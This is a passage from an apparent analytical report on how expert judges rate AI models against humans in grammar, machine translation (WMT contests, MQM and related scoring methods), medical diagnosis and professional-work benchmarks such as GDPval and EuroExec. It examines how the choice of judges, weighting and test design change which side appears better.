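The results still impressed other linguists. Tom McCoy of Yale was surprised that o1 recognised ambiguity so well, since people rely on common sense for this. David Mortensen of Carnegie Mellon thought the study appeared to refute the claim that language models are "not really doing language". He said that training methods make it hard for models to generalise, but he expects models to eventually understand our language better than we do. According to Quanta Magazine, no model had yet taught linguists anything new about language. Such a discovery would be stronger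 evidence of superhuman analysis than a perfect score, because linguists could check it against speakers' judgements.

### Dialects, school rules and smaller languages

"Error-free" usually means free of errors in standard written English. In African American English, "She be working" means that she works regularly, and "She working" means that she is working now. A system that changes both to "She is working" makes the grammar standard but removes this difference in meaning, which is an error by the standards of people who speak the dialect.

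School rules cause similar trouble. Dentella and colleagues count a sentence containing "the child who the lawnmower had startled" as grammatical, but acknowledge that sticklers would insist on "whom". They note that linguists avoid this problem by asking people to judge sentences by how they actually speak and to ignore what they learned was proper. This gives reliable results even with speakers of dying varieties who have had little formal education. An answer key for a dialect is therefore possible, but its speakers have to supply the judgements.

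Error-free grammar in English is poor evidence that a model will write correct Quechua or Welsh. A model is likely to make more mistakes in a language with little published text, because it has seen fewer examples, and those mistakes are more likely to be missed if the language has few speakers. With the invented languages, a model could sometimes work out a rule from 40 words, but the instructions specified which sounds to look at, and finding one rule about sounds is far easier than writing a correct letter.

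### What correct sentences leave out

The sentence "The Danube flows through Paris" is grammatical but false. In *Let's Be Objective about Large Language Models*, Saba distinguishes fluency from competence and suggests testing competence with tasks that have checkable answers, such as turning an English question into a database query. If the query returns the wrong records, the system has misunderstood the question. His examples depend on knowledge that grammar doesn't provide. "Plastic knife" and "plastic factory" have the same structure, but a plastic knife is made of plastic and a plastic factory makes plastic. Saba wrote that models failed completely at some inferences like this. That is unlikely to be true of current models, but the test is useful whether they pass or fail.

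Leivada (2025) argues that reasoning and a connection to the real world can't emerge from statistical prediction. Error-free grammar isn't evidence against this view, since a system could write perfectly about things it doesn't understand, but it isn't evidence for the view either. Testing whether a model can reason requires problems that need reasoning.

Error-free grammar is even weaker evidence of good style. Dickens begins *Bleak House* with the one-word sentence "London." and continues for several sentences without a main verb. Adding the missing verbs would make the opening worse, even though it would then contain fewer grammatical errors.

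## Machine translation and the quality of the judges

A German translation can have perfect grammar and still get the meaning of the English original wrong. To judge the translation, a person has to know both languages well and compare the two texts closely, which takes time. Claims that machines translate as well as people are older than most claims of human-level performance on language tasks, so researchers have had years to repeat the comparisons with more careful judges.

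### The parity claim of 2018

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They also found it significantly better than a set of non-professional translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the translation conveyed the meaning. The system's translations and the professionals' were rated so similarly that chance could explain the difference.

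Antonio Toral and colleagues, in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, noticed that about half of the Chinese sentences were translations from English. Translators tend to write simpler, more regular prose than original authors, so translating these sentences back into English is easier than translating text originally written in Chinese. When Toral and colleagues looked only at sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations ranked higher than the machine's. Judges who were professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations. The study also found important problems in the human translations, so the system had been compared with weaker work than the word "professional" suggests.

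Judging one sentence at a time also hides inconsistencies between sentences. Suppose a Chinese article names a mayor once and then leaves out the pronoun, as Chinese often does. A system that translates each sentence separately might call the mayor "he" in one sentence and "she" in the next. Each sentence seems acceptable on its own, so a judge can notice the change only by reading them together.

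Samuel Läubli and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, concluded that weaknesses in the evaluation had produced the finding of parity. The professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than the machine's. The ratings depended on who the raters were, how much context they saw and how the translators had prepared the human versions. Läubli and colleagues recommended that the raters be professional translators, see whole documents in their original language, and rate fluency as well as accuracy.

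All of these studies used the same machine translations and changed only the evaluation. The reversal is weak evidence about current models, which can translate a whole document at once, but the same weaknesses in evaluation could distort a comparison with any system.

### From marked errors to a score

The two most widely used methods today ask raters to mark errors as well as, or instead of, giving an overall impression. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, describe both. The more detailed one is MQM, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics:

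1. The rater highlights each piece of text that contains an error.
2. She gives the error a category, such as mistranslation, grammar or style. The core version has 36 subcategories.
3. She marks it as minor or major. A major error seriously changes the meaning, makes the text hard to read or makes it less useful.
4. The score is five times the number of major errors plus the number of minor ones. Zero is perfect, and a lower score is better.

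*Error-span annotation*, or ESA, drops the error categories. The rater highlights errors, marks each one as minor or major, and gives the translation an overall score from 0 to 100. Under the guidelines, a score of 33 means that some of the meaning is preserved, and 66 means that most of it is. Organisers normally rank systems by this overall score, so the highlighted errors mainly help the rater read closely.

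Suppose that a French library puts up the notice "La bibliothèque ferme à 18 heures. Merci de rendre vos livres avant."

| Translation | Errors | MQM score |
|---|---|---|
| "The library closes at 8 p.m. Please return your books before then." | One major (18 heures is 6 p.m.) | 5 |
| "The library shuts itself at 6 p.m. Thanks to return your books before." | Three minor | 3 |

The second translation scores better under the MQM formula, although no native speaker would write it. That ranking seems right for a visitor, who would arrive at seven and find the doors locked after reading the first translation. A publisher choosing a translator for a novel might prefer the person who wrote the first one. The weight of five for a major error is a convention, and the first translation would score better if the weight were two.

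### The annual contest from 2024 to 2026

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run the field's main contest for two decades. Companies and universities submit systems, and human raters judge the output. In many language pairs, the raters also judge a human translation without being told which one it is. The organisers sort the entries into clusters so that every entry in a higher cluster is significantly better than every entry in a lower one.

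*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human translations were in the winning cluster in 7 of 11 language pairs. In the other four, raters scored at least one system significantly higher than the human translation. A place in the winning cluster means only that the ratings did not separate the human translation from the best systems, so it did not necessarily rank first. Hasty ratings also separate fewer entries than careful ones.

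The 2025 contest covered 30 language pairs, and people rated the translations in half of them. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) subtitled their report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy ...". Easy texts are a problem for parity claims because a mediocre translator and an excellent one may both translate them without mistakes.

One of the 2025 language pairs, English to Japanese, shows how much the human translation's rank can depend on what the judges see. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated ten translations, one of them human, of each of 97 roughly paragraph-length segments. They saw between one and four translations on the screen at a time.

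| Translations shown together | Human translation's score | Best system's score | Human translation's place out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5 | 80.4 | 5th |
| 2 | 81.2 | 86.2 | Joint 4th |
| 3 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 3rd |
| 4 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 3rd |

When raters saw four translations on the screen, the gap between the human translation and the leader shrank from 4.9 points to 1.4. Zouhar and colleagues expected comparison to help because raters who notice a mistake in one translation are more likely to notice it in another, and they can see how other translators handled the sentence. A free translation that looks odd by itself may also look more reasonable beside three others. However, two raters who scored the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average, so part of the change is probably noise. On the study's scale, a translation that scores from 65 to 80 needs light proofreading,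 and "very good" starts at 85. The human translation averaged below 85 in every condition.

WMT adopted this kind of side-by-side rating in 2026. The organisers of WMT (2026) also planned "dynamic sampling", which gives more of the raters' time to the strongest systems. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. After a first round in which people rate every system, each system's chance of receiving the next rating is inversely proportional to its current rank. With ten systems, the leader gets about 34% of the further ratings and the last gets about 3%. This makes it easier to decide which of the top systems is best. But people then rate different systems on different texts, so a system might rank higher because its texts were easier. To correct for this, the method estimates how difficult each text is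 and fills in the missing ratings before calculating the averages.

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recalculated rankings from the published 2026 ratings for sixteen language pairs with 44 entries. Two of the entries were human. Translators produced one from scratch and the other by *post-editing*, which means correcting a machine translation. The unaided translators came first, and the post-editors came eighth or second, depending on how Kanojia and colleagues calculated the average.

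This jump occurs because raters scored a video transcript as a single item but scored a document from a piece of software in up to 37 parts. One software document can therefore count as much as 37 videos when every part has equal weight, but videos dominate if the weighting is by document. Videos made up 20% of the segments that Kanojia and colleagues analysed for their own entry but 66% of the documents. The post-editors scored higher on videos (83.4) than on everything else (79.7). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on plain text but only 74.7 on documents that came with a video or a screenshot.

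Some of this difference may come from the source material rather than translation ability. WMT supplied transcripts made by a speech recognition program, which contained errors, and the raters judged the translations against the original video. Systems could use the audio but didn't have to. If the human translators watched the video while a system worked from a faulty transcript, they weren't doing quite the same task.

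Kanojia and colleagues call the ranks descriptive because raters saw different texts for different entries. The human entries also appeared in only six of sixteen language pairs. First place in 2026 is therefore good evidence that unaided translators are still among the best, but weaker evidence that they are better than every system.

### Thirteen translators with more time

Popov and colleagues asked what would happen to the 2024 results if the judges were better qualified and took longer. They chose English to Russian, where systems were already strong, and used 497 segments from news, fiction, social media and speech. For each segment, they compared the human translation from the contest with the outputs of the seven top-rated systems.

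Thirteen professional translators did the main assessment. All had degrees in linguistics or translation and had passed an editing test and an interview. They used a new method called RATE, which has about ten error categories, five levels of severity instead of two, and separate scores from 0 to 100 for accuracy and fluency. Their instructions included an example of a mistranslation, a Russian version of "We've all been there" that says everyone has physically been to the place. A second group, made up of in-house evaluators, used ordinary error-span annotation. They were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they didn't need a degree or experience as translators.

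The table compares both groups with the contest's own raters. The last two columns show where the human translation ranked among the eight, first by the overall score and then by the MQM formula.

| Judges | Median time per translated segment | Errors found per segment | Place by overall score | Place by MQM formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 3rd | 1st |
| In-house evaluators | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 | 3rd | 4th |
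| Professional translators | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 | 1st | 3rd |

The human translation ranked anywhere from first to fourth, and better judges did not consistently raise or lower its rank. With better judges, it rose from third to first by the overall score, which for the professionals is the average of accuracy and fluency, but fell from first to third by the MQM formula. The table therefore contains support both for and against the claim that machines had overtaken people in 2024.

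The professionals separated the systems better. On these segments, the contest raters' overall scores put seven of the eight translations in one cluster, so their order within it could easily be due to chance. The professionals' scores produced seven clusters. The human translation's third place with the contest raters is therefore weak evidence of its quality, and its later places are better supported. It still came first with the professionals only very narrowly, scoring 83.94 against 83.87 for a system called Dubformer.

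The professionals may also have marked more errors because they were fussier. Popov and colleagues report that the professionals' marks covered 90% of the errors the contest raters had found, while the contest raters' marks covered only 21% of the professionals'. This suggests that the professionals found the same errors and many more. But the calculation counts a segment as fully covered when there were no errors to cover, and the contest raters often marked none, so the 90% is probably too high. When three in-house evaluators marked the same segments, their marked errors overlapped by 59%, so personal taste may have influenced many of their marks. However, the professionals gave only 0.33 errors per segment the lowest severity rating, which includes debatable choices. Even without those, they found more than six times as many errors as the contest raters.

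The study changed the judges and the method together, so it doesn't show exactly how much each one mattered. Comparing the in-house evaluators with the contest raters helps separate the two effects, because the evaluators used almost the same method and still found five times as many errors. Their qualifications and the extra two minutes are more likely to explain the increase than their seeing all eight translations together. In the English–Japanese experiment, raters marked fewer errors per segment when they saw several translations than when they saw one.

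Five of the six people who wrote the study work at Yandex, which had a system in the comparison. This could have led to favouritism, but there are few signs of it. The professionals ranked Yandex's system fifth overall, as the contest raters had, and placed it sixth for accuracy and third for fluency. The study is also limited because it has only one human translation and its systems are now two years old.

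### Accuracy and fluency

The human translation's changing rank makes more sense when accuracy and fluency are separate. These are the professionals' scores for the three strongest entries.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 |
| Human translation | 80.81 | 87.08 |

Two systems conveyed the meaning better than the translator did, and the translator wrote better Russian than any system. Which one is best depends on how much each quality counts. If accuracy has weight *w* and fluency has weight 1 − *w*, the human translation's lead over Dubformer is

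3.00(1 − *w*) − 2.84*w* = 3.00 − 5.84*w*,

which is positive only if *w* is below 0.514. A judge who thinks accuracy is slightly more important than fluency should therefore prefer Dubformer, and one who weighs them equally should call it a draw. The choice between the translator and Claude 3.5 is less delicate, because Claude wins only if accuracy has at least 84% of the weight.

The MQM formula has a similar weighting. In the professionals' annotations, errors of meaning averaged 3.89 out of 5 in severity, and other errors, such as clumsy phrasing, averaged 2.74. Popov and colleagues converted severities 4 and 5 to major errors on the MQM scale, and 2 and 3 to minor errors. An inaccurate translation therefore receives five-point penalties, while a clumsy one mostly receives one-point penalties.

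Their alternative is to add up the severities directly. In the library example, the wrong closing time might have a severity of 4, and the three clumsy phrases severities of 3, 3 and 2. The inaccurate translation then scores 4 and the clumsy one 8, which reverses their MQM order. On the Russian data, this method ranked the human translation second, statistically tied with Dubformer and Claude 3.5.

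No formula for weighing accuracy against fluency suits every text. Accuracy should matter most in a medicine leaflet, where "twice a day" must not become "every two days", but a clumsy joke in a comic novel fails even if every word is accurate. The two qualities can also be hard to separate. One Russian headline in the RATE instructions seemed to say that the actress Rachel Brosnahan would play both Lois Lane and Clark Kent. The instructions classify this as a fluency error because readers can guess what it means, but another judge might reasonably call it a mistake in meaning.

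Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have passed human translators in accuracy, but on these texts the systems had passed only one human translation. A different professional might have made fewer errors of meaning, and the study can't show how much translators vary. The same limit applies to its finding that the human version was more fluent.

### What counts as a human translation

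It has recently become less clear what counts as the human entry in a translation contest, because many translators now start from machine output. For 2026, the organisers of WMT encouraged translators to do this when preparing human references, and many language pairs had no human reference. For the contest's separate task of scoring translations automatically, WMT told participants that any references would be post-edited machine output, machine translations selected by a program, or a combination of the two.

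The two kinds of human translation can get very different scores. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to judge every entry in 21 language pairs. In three passes, the model compared each translation with the original for accuracy, read the translation alone for fluency, and read the whole document for consistency in names and terms. In the German translation of one Czech article, it caught an error that turned a tradition of making files, the metalworking tool, into a tradition of pilgrims. The score was the sum of the errors' severities, each rated from 1 to 4.

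Post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3, better than any system. Professionals' translations from scratch averaged 13.3, behind most of the strong systems. If this model is a good judge, the best systems now translate better than unaided professionals, and professionals are most useful as editors of machine output.

Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. Post-edited text may be more polished because it has been through two stages of work. Or the model may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the original's structure, as machine output usually does, and lower scores to the freer translations of someone who starts from scratch. Kim and colleagues had no human ratings and left the question open.

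The human ratings that Kanojia and colleagues analysed point towards the second explanation. People ranked translation from scratch first overall and never ranked post-editing above it. Other results also suggest that GPT-4.1 mini's judgement differs from people's. It gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an average rank of 10.5, while the human ratings put Gemini among the strongest systems. In Ladin, a language of northern Italy with few speakers, it gave first place to GPT OSS 120B, whose average rank was 18.4. GPT-4.1 mini may not know enough Ladin to notice mistakes. But it also ranked translation from scratch only 15th in Czech to German, where poor knowledge of the language is a much less plausible explanation.

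The comparison between the two human entries is still uncertain because they mostly came from different language pairs. Kim and colleagues list both entries for only two pairs, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese. If the unaided translators worked in pairs with more generous raters, they would rank higher even if their translations were no better.

The choice of formula also matters here. In the human ratings, unaided translations had 1.22 marked errors per segment, of which 0.30 were major. Post-edited translations had 0.81, of which 0.36 were major. The MQM formula gives 2.42 for the first and 2.25 for the second, which would put the post-editors slightly ahead. This pattern fits how people edit, since post-editors start with fluent machine-translated sentences and make fewer small slips, but may overlook a serious mistake in a sentence that reads well.

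Post-editing also doesn't always improve a translation. *LocQE* (2026) describes a company's English-to-German data in which an AI system corrected a machine translation and a person then corrected the result. Raters preferred the final version to the original machine translation 61% of the time, and preferred the original 14% of the time. In that 14%, the edits had either made the text worse or replaced one acceptable wording with another that the rater liked less.

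A contest that uses post-edited machine translations as its human baseline measures what a person and a machine can do together. If a system matches that baseline, the person's corrections added nothing the raters could detect. If the post-edited version wins, people can still improve the machine's work, but they might do worse than the machine when translating unaided. Only a comparison with unaided translators can show whether a system translates better than people do.

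The 2026 data allow a rough comparison of unaided translators with some of the strongest systems, because both can be scored against a set of program-selected machine translations that Kanojia and colleagues entered. These translations scored 5.7 points below the unaided translators on the same segments. They scored about 3.7 points below the average of six of the strongest systems in Czech to German, English to Estonian and English to Icelandic, the three language pairs in Kanojia and colleagues' data for which Kim and colleagues list an unaided translation. This suggests that unaided translators were about two points ahead of the six systems' average. Each of the two differences has a margin of error of more than a point, and the best of the six systems may have been closer to the unaided translators than the average was.

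### Settling a parity claim for one language pair

Suppose a company claims that its system translates English news into German as well as professionals do. To test this, evaluators should use complete articles that journalists wrote in English, recent enough that the system can't have seen translations of them. At least three professional translators should each translate all the articles without machine help, at their normal pace and pay. With only one translator, evaluators can't tell whether the system has matched the profession or one person working below their usual standard. Evaluators could include a post-edited machine translation as a separate entry.

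Other professional translators, all native speakers of German, should then compare the versions side by side without knowing where they came from. They need the whole article and several minutes for each paragraph. A program could do this far more cheaply, but Kanojia and colleagues found that three widely used scoring programs sometimes scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh when the task was to translate into Kazakh.

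Before anyone sees a score, both sides have to agree on how to combine accuracy and fluency, whether to average over paragraphs or articles, and how small a difference counts as parity. "No significant difference" is easier to get in a small test, so a better rule is that the whole margin of error around the difference must lie within, for example, two points of zero.

That requires a large test, because individual judges are so inconsistent. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its translation models, ten annotators with degrees in English scored the same translations, and their scores for each one had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points. This implies that two annotators would typically differ by about 18 points, which agrees well with the 17 to 20 points in the English–Japanese experiment. If one judge scores the system's version of a paragraph and another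 scores the translator's, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 15.57 × √2 = 22 points from this inconsistency alone. Over *n* paragraphs, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × 22 / √*n*.

The margin is 4.4 points for the 97 paragraphs in the English–Japanese experiment, 1.9 points for 500 paragraphs, and about 1 point for 2,000. It would be smaller if the same judge scored both versions, because a strict judge is strict with both. But some paragraphs suit one translator better than another, which would make it larger.

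With 500 paragraphs, the company could prove parity within two points only if the measured difference were almost exactly zero, so 2,000 is more realistic. Comparing the system with one translator on 2,000 paragraphs would take about 420 hours at the pace of Popov and colleagues' professionals, or 32 hours for each of 13 judges. It would take 38 hours in total at the contest raters' pace, which helps explain why organisers have accepted quick ratings.

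A second group of judges should then repeat part of the work. If they reverse the result, the claim fails, however small the first group's margin of error was. A claim that the system is better than professionals would be easier to defend if the system led on both accuracy and fluency, because changing the weight given to each could not then reverse the verdict. In the English–Russian comparison, no system beat the human translation on both.

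## Reasoning quality as judged by experts

Experts judging a diagnosis or a business plan have no equivalent of the original text that judges of a translation can check, so they rely on their own knowledge and on how convincing the reasoning seems. If they prefer a system's reasoning to a colleague's, it may be because the reasoning is better, or it may be because it is clearly laid out and sounds confident.

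### Conclusions, arguments and presentation

Suppose someone asks three people whether 1900 was a leap year. It wasn't, because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Ruth says no, because leap years always end in 4 or 8. Her conclusion is correct, but her reason is false. Omar says yes, because every year divisible by four is a leap year and 1900 is 4 × 475. His argument is valid, meaning its conclusion must be true if its premises are, but his first premise is false. Lena writes a well-organised page about the calendar reforms of Julius Caesar and Pope Gregory XIII, and ends by saying that 1900 was clearly a leap year. Her conclusion is wrong and she gives no argument for it, but a reader in a hurry might trust her most.

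A teacher with an answer key would give Ruth the mark, while a logician would prefer Omar's answer. Expert ratings of reasoning often combine all three qualities in one score. Researchers may be able to separate them in medicine, because later evidence can show whether a diagnosis was right.

### A claim of superhuman diagnosis

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, two early reasoning models, in six experiments. They reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". *Science* published the study in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, without "superhuman" in the title or abstract. The table gives the published version's main comparisons with physicians. Attending physicians are fully qualified,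 and residents are still in training.

| Cases | Measure | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases, each in four stages | Write-ups with a perfect score for documenting the reasoning | 98% | Attending 35%, residents 22% |
| 18 of those cases, first stage only | Share of dangerous diagnoses that the list included | 92% (median) | No significant difference |
| Five cases about what to do next | Median score | 89% | 34% |
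| Six diagnostic cases | Median score | 97% | 74% |
| 76 emergency patients on arrival | Lists with the right or a very close diagnosis | 67% | 55% and 50% |

The first two rows come from the same set of cases. The model's write-ups were far better than the physicians', but the model was not significantly better at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. The scale in the first row measures how well a doctor documents her reasoning, and language models are very good at producing complete, orderly documents. But the second comparison had at most 18 responses per group, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

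The physicians' scores on the five management cases and the six diagnostic cases came from earlier trials, so the graders marked only the model's answers and presumably knew that a model had written them. The model's lead of about 20 points on the diagnostic cases was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 40.9). The published abstract nevertheless states that the model outperformed the physicians in all experiments.

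The emergency room experiment was much better protected against the effects of style. Two physicians and two models received the same text from each patient's record and listed up to five possible diagnoses. The researchers extracted the names of the diagnoses, had a language model spell out abbreviations, and put every list in the same format. A doctor checked 100 of the rewritten lists and found one error. The two graders then scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

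When the patients arrived, o1 had the right or a very close diagnosis for 51 of the 76, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. When they were admitted to a ward, the numbers were 62, 60 and 53, so the model was only two patients ahead of the better physician. The graders saw only lists of diseases, so good prose can't explain these results.

However, the same two graders had also decided each patient's final diagnosis from the full medical record, so a list would have lost marks for including a disease the hospital's doctors never found. The human baseline was also only two internal medicine specialists at a Boston hospital.

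Independent experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* praised the study but thought its task was narrow. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that the model gave second opinions from text and made no decisions about care. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong. The model could average 67% and still do much worse on, say, elderly patients.

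### What doctors did with the model's advice

The earlier trials also tested whether doctors recognise good reasoning from a model. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked on diagnostic cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. According to a review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. But GPT-4 alone scored 92% on these cases.

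The physicians may have seen the right answer and rejected it, or they may have asked GPT-4 only about part of the case and never seen its full reasoning. If they rejected the right answer, that counts against the idea that experts can judge work that is better than their own.

Results on the management cases were different. In the trial *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions about five patients. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, about the same as GPT-4 alone, compared with 34% for those without it. Xing suggests that doctors may have deferred to the model without realising it, but that wouldn't explain the diagnostic trial, where physicians scored far below the model they were using. The review also reports that doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each management case, which may account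 for some of the difference in scores.

### From written cases to patients

Recent studies in African clinics compared expert ratings of a model's contribution with patient outcomes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each patient, a health worker wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments on it and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and later rated both plans without knowing which was revised. For some patients, three academic physicians also rated the plans from the written notes alone.

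The academic physicians preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the patients found little or no improvement, even though the health workers had changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The evidence from laboratory tests was mixed. The model led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not detect significantly more cases of these conditions.

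The academic physicians could see whether a plan was complete and consistent with the notes, but not whether the health worker had overlooked a symptom. But missing information only partly explains the model's poor results. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

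A larger trial in Kenya found a similar contrast. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with or without a language model's advice. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the consultations. The odds of the experts judging a diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the model, and the odds for a treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the result slightly favoured the model but was not statistically significant.

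This doesn't prove that the experts were responding to presentation. Most patients at a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions may not change many outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more failure per 1,000 patients. Thirteen fewer would be a large improvement, since the failure rate is about 20 per 1,000.

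*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study in the same network of clinics, used physicians' ratings and reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had an almost identical tool. In the later trial, the experts' ratings also improved, but the researchers found no difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly. Better ratings therefore aren't enough to show that patients received better treatment.

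Plausible advice can also be harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations from the model in 115 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. Some clinicians may have planned the same treatment before they saw the advice, but they still didn't recognise it as harmful.

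### Two tests of professional work

Outside medicine, the best-known comparison of models with professionals is GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work and produced a document, spreadsheet or presentation for each. Other people in the same occupation then compared the human version with a model's version, without knowing which was which.

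OpenAI usually reports the share of comparisons that a model wins or ties. If a model wins 30 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 50, it scores 50%. The professionals score 70% by the same rule, so the model's 50% does not mean parity.

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons and OpenAI's GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%. OpenAI noted that Claude was especially good at appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 was especially good at accuracy. Claude's lead is consistent with polish influencing the graders, although Claude may have had other strengths. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

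The tasks also leave out part of professional work. Each one comes with complete instructions, whereas a real accountant may spend half the job finding out what the client needs. The graders judge the finished document, not whether following it helped the client.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about models. Forty-seven experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on real cases in Europe. Each question came with a checklist of five to ten things that a good answer should contain. Experts spent more than 4,000 hours marking answers from six models. An answer counted as solving the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on general qualities such as reasoning and communication.

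The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions. For 33 of them, the experts who wrote the questions also wrote ideal answers, and other experts marked these without knowing who wrote them. The human answers had a solve rate of 92.4%, compared with 39.4% for Fable 5 on the same 33 questions. Comparing 92.4% with Fable 5's 56.9% on all questions therefore understates the human lead.

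| On the 33 shared questions | Human experts | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved | 92.4% | 39.4% |
| Checklist items met | 94.9% | 54.8% |
| General quality, out of 5 | 4.33 | 4.04 |
| Ranked first of seven answers | 74.2% | 9.1% |

The general quality scores are close, and most of the difference in the solve rate comes from the checklist. But the people who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists, so they knew exactly what the markers would look for and could be expected to do well.

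The questions were also selected to be hard for models. Before a question could enter the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered it several times and another model marked the answers. If the answers met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the author had to change the question or the checklist and try again. This took about 30 attempts per question. The human answers did not go through a similar test. After that many revisions to make a model fail, a checklist may include items that most good executives would also leave out.

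In one published example, the head of a German supermarket chain asks for a one-page memo recommending one of three ways to grow. The grading checklist has eight items, including the total labour costs with and without entering Italy, and spending in each of five years broken down by type. The executive requests neither, and it would be hard to fit everything on one page. The model's memo met about two of the eight items.

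The memo also contained a real error. It said that growth of 2–3% a year would add €1.5–1.9 billion to revenue of €12 billion over five years, but 2% a year would add only

12 × (1.02⁵ − 1) = 1.25

billion euros. One marker gave the memo 5 out of 5 for communication and 2 for reasoning. An expert can therefore separate the two when the form asks for separate scores.

### Why the two tests disagree

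EuroExec's checklist and pass mark explain only part of the difference from GDPval. EuroExec's markers also ranked the answers by preference, and they put the human answer first 74% of the time. Fable 5 therefore beat the human answer in at most 26% of the rankings, whereas GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons on GDPval. Fable 5 is the newer model, so progress in AI can't explain why it did worse.

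The tasks probably matter more. A well-specified spreadsheet task requires care and completeness, while an executive decision depends on local knowledge, such as knowing when a German company must consult its works council. EuroExec's markers had also just gone through the checklist, which may have made them prefer the answer written by the checklist's author.

The comparison groups also differ, and their job titles describe them poorly. EuroExec calls its tasks "executive", but the contributors' pay was based on what early-career professionals earn. They did have first-hand experience of the cases, which may matter more than seniority. Testing other executives who had not seen the checklist on the same questions could settle much of this. The human lead would be convincing if they also solved about 90%, but if they solved 50%, most of the lead would have come from writing the checklist.

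### What a preference shows when experts disagree

Experts' preferences are also less stable than a single percentage suggests. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed peer reviewers' scores for 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences. They compared pairs of papers from the same conference to see whether different sets of reviewers ranked them in the same order. The reviewers agreed 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

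Suppose one paper in each pair really is better, and each set of reviewers identifies it with probability *q*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.61,

which gives *q* = 0.73. If a model's work were better than a person's in every single comparison, judges this reliable would prefer it only 73% of the time. A result of 50% could mean that the two are equally good or that the judges can't tell them apart.

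If five such judges made independent errors, their majority would pick the better paper about 88% of the time. But a larger panel doesn't help if reviewers disagree because one values a bold idea and another a careful method.

The 61% figure probably understates how much experts agree when they read the same work. The reviewers who scored one paper had usually not read the other, so a strict reviewer of the better paper and a generous reviewer of the worse one could reverse their order. In EuroExec, each marker ranked all the answers to a question. Two markers' rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.34, which means they ordered about 67% of pairs the same way if there were no ties. That is higher than 61%, but disagreeing on one pair in three is still a lot. The two people who marked the supermarket memo gave it average quality scores of 4.2 and 1.8.

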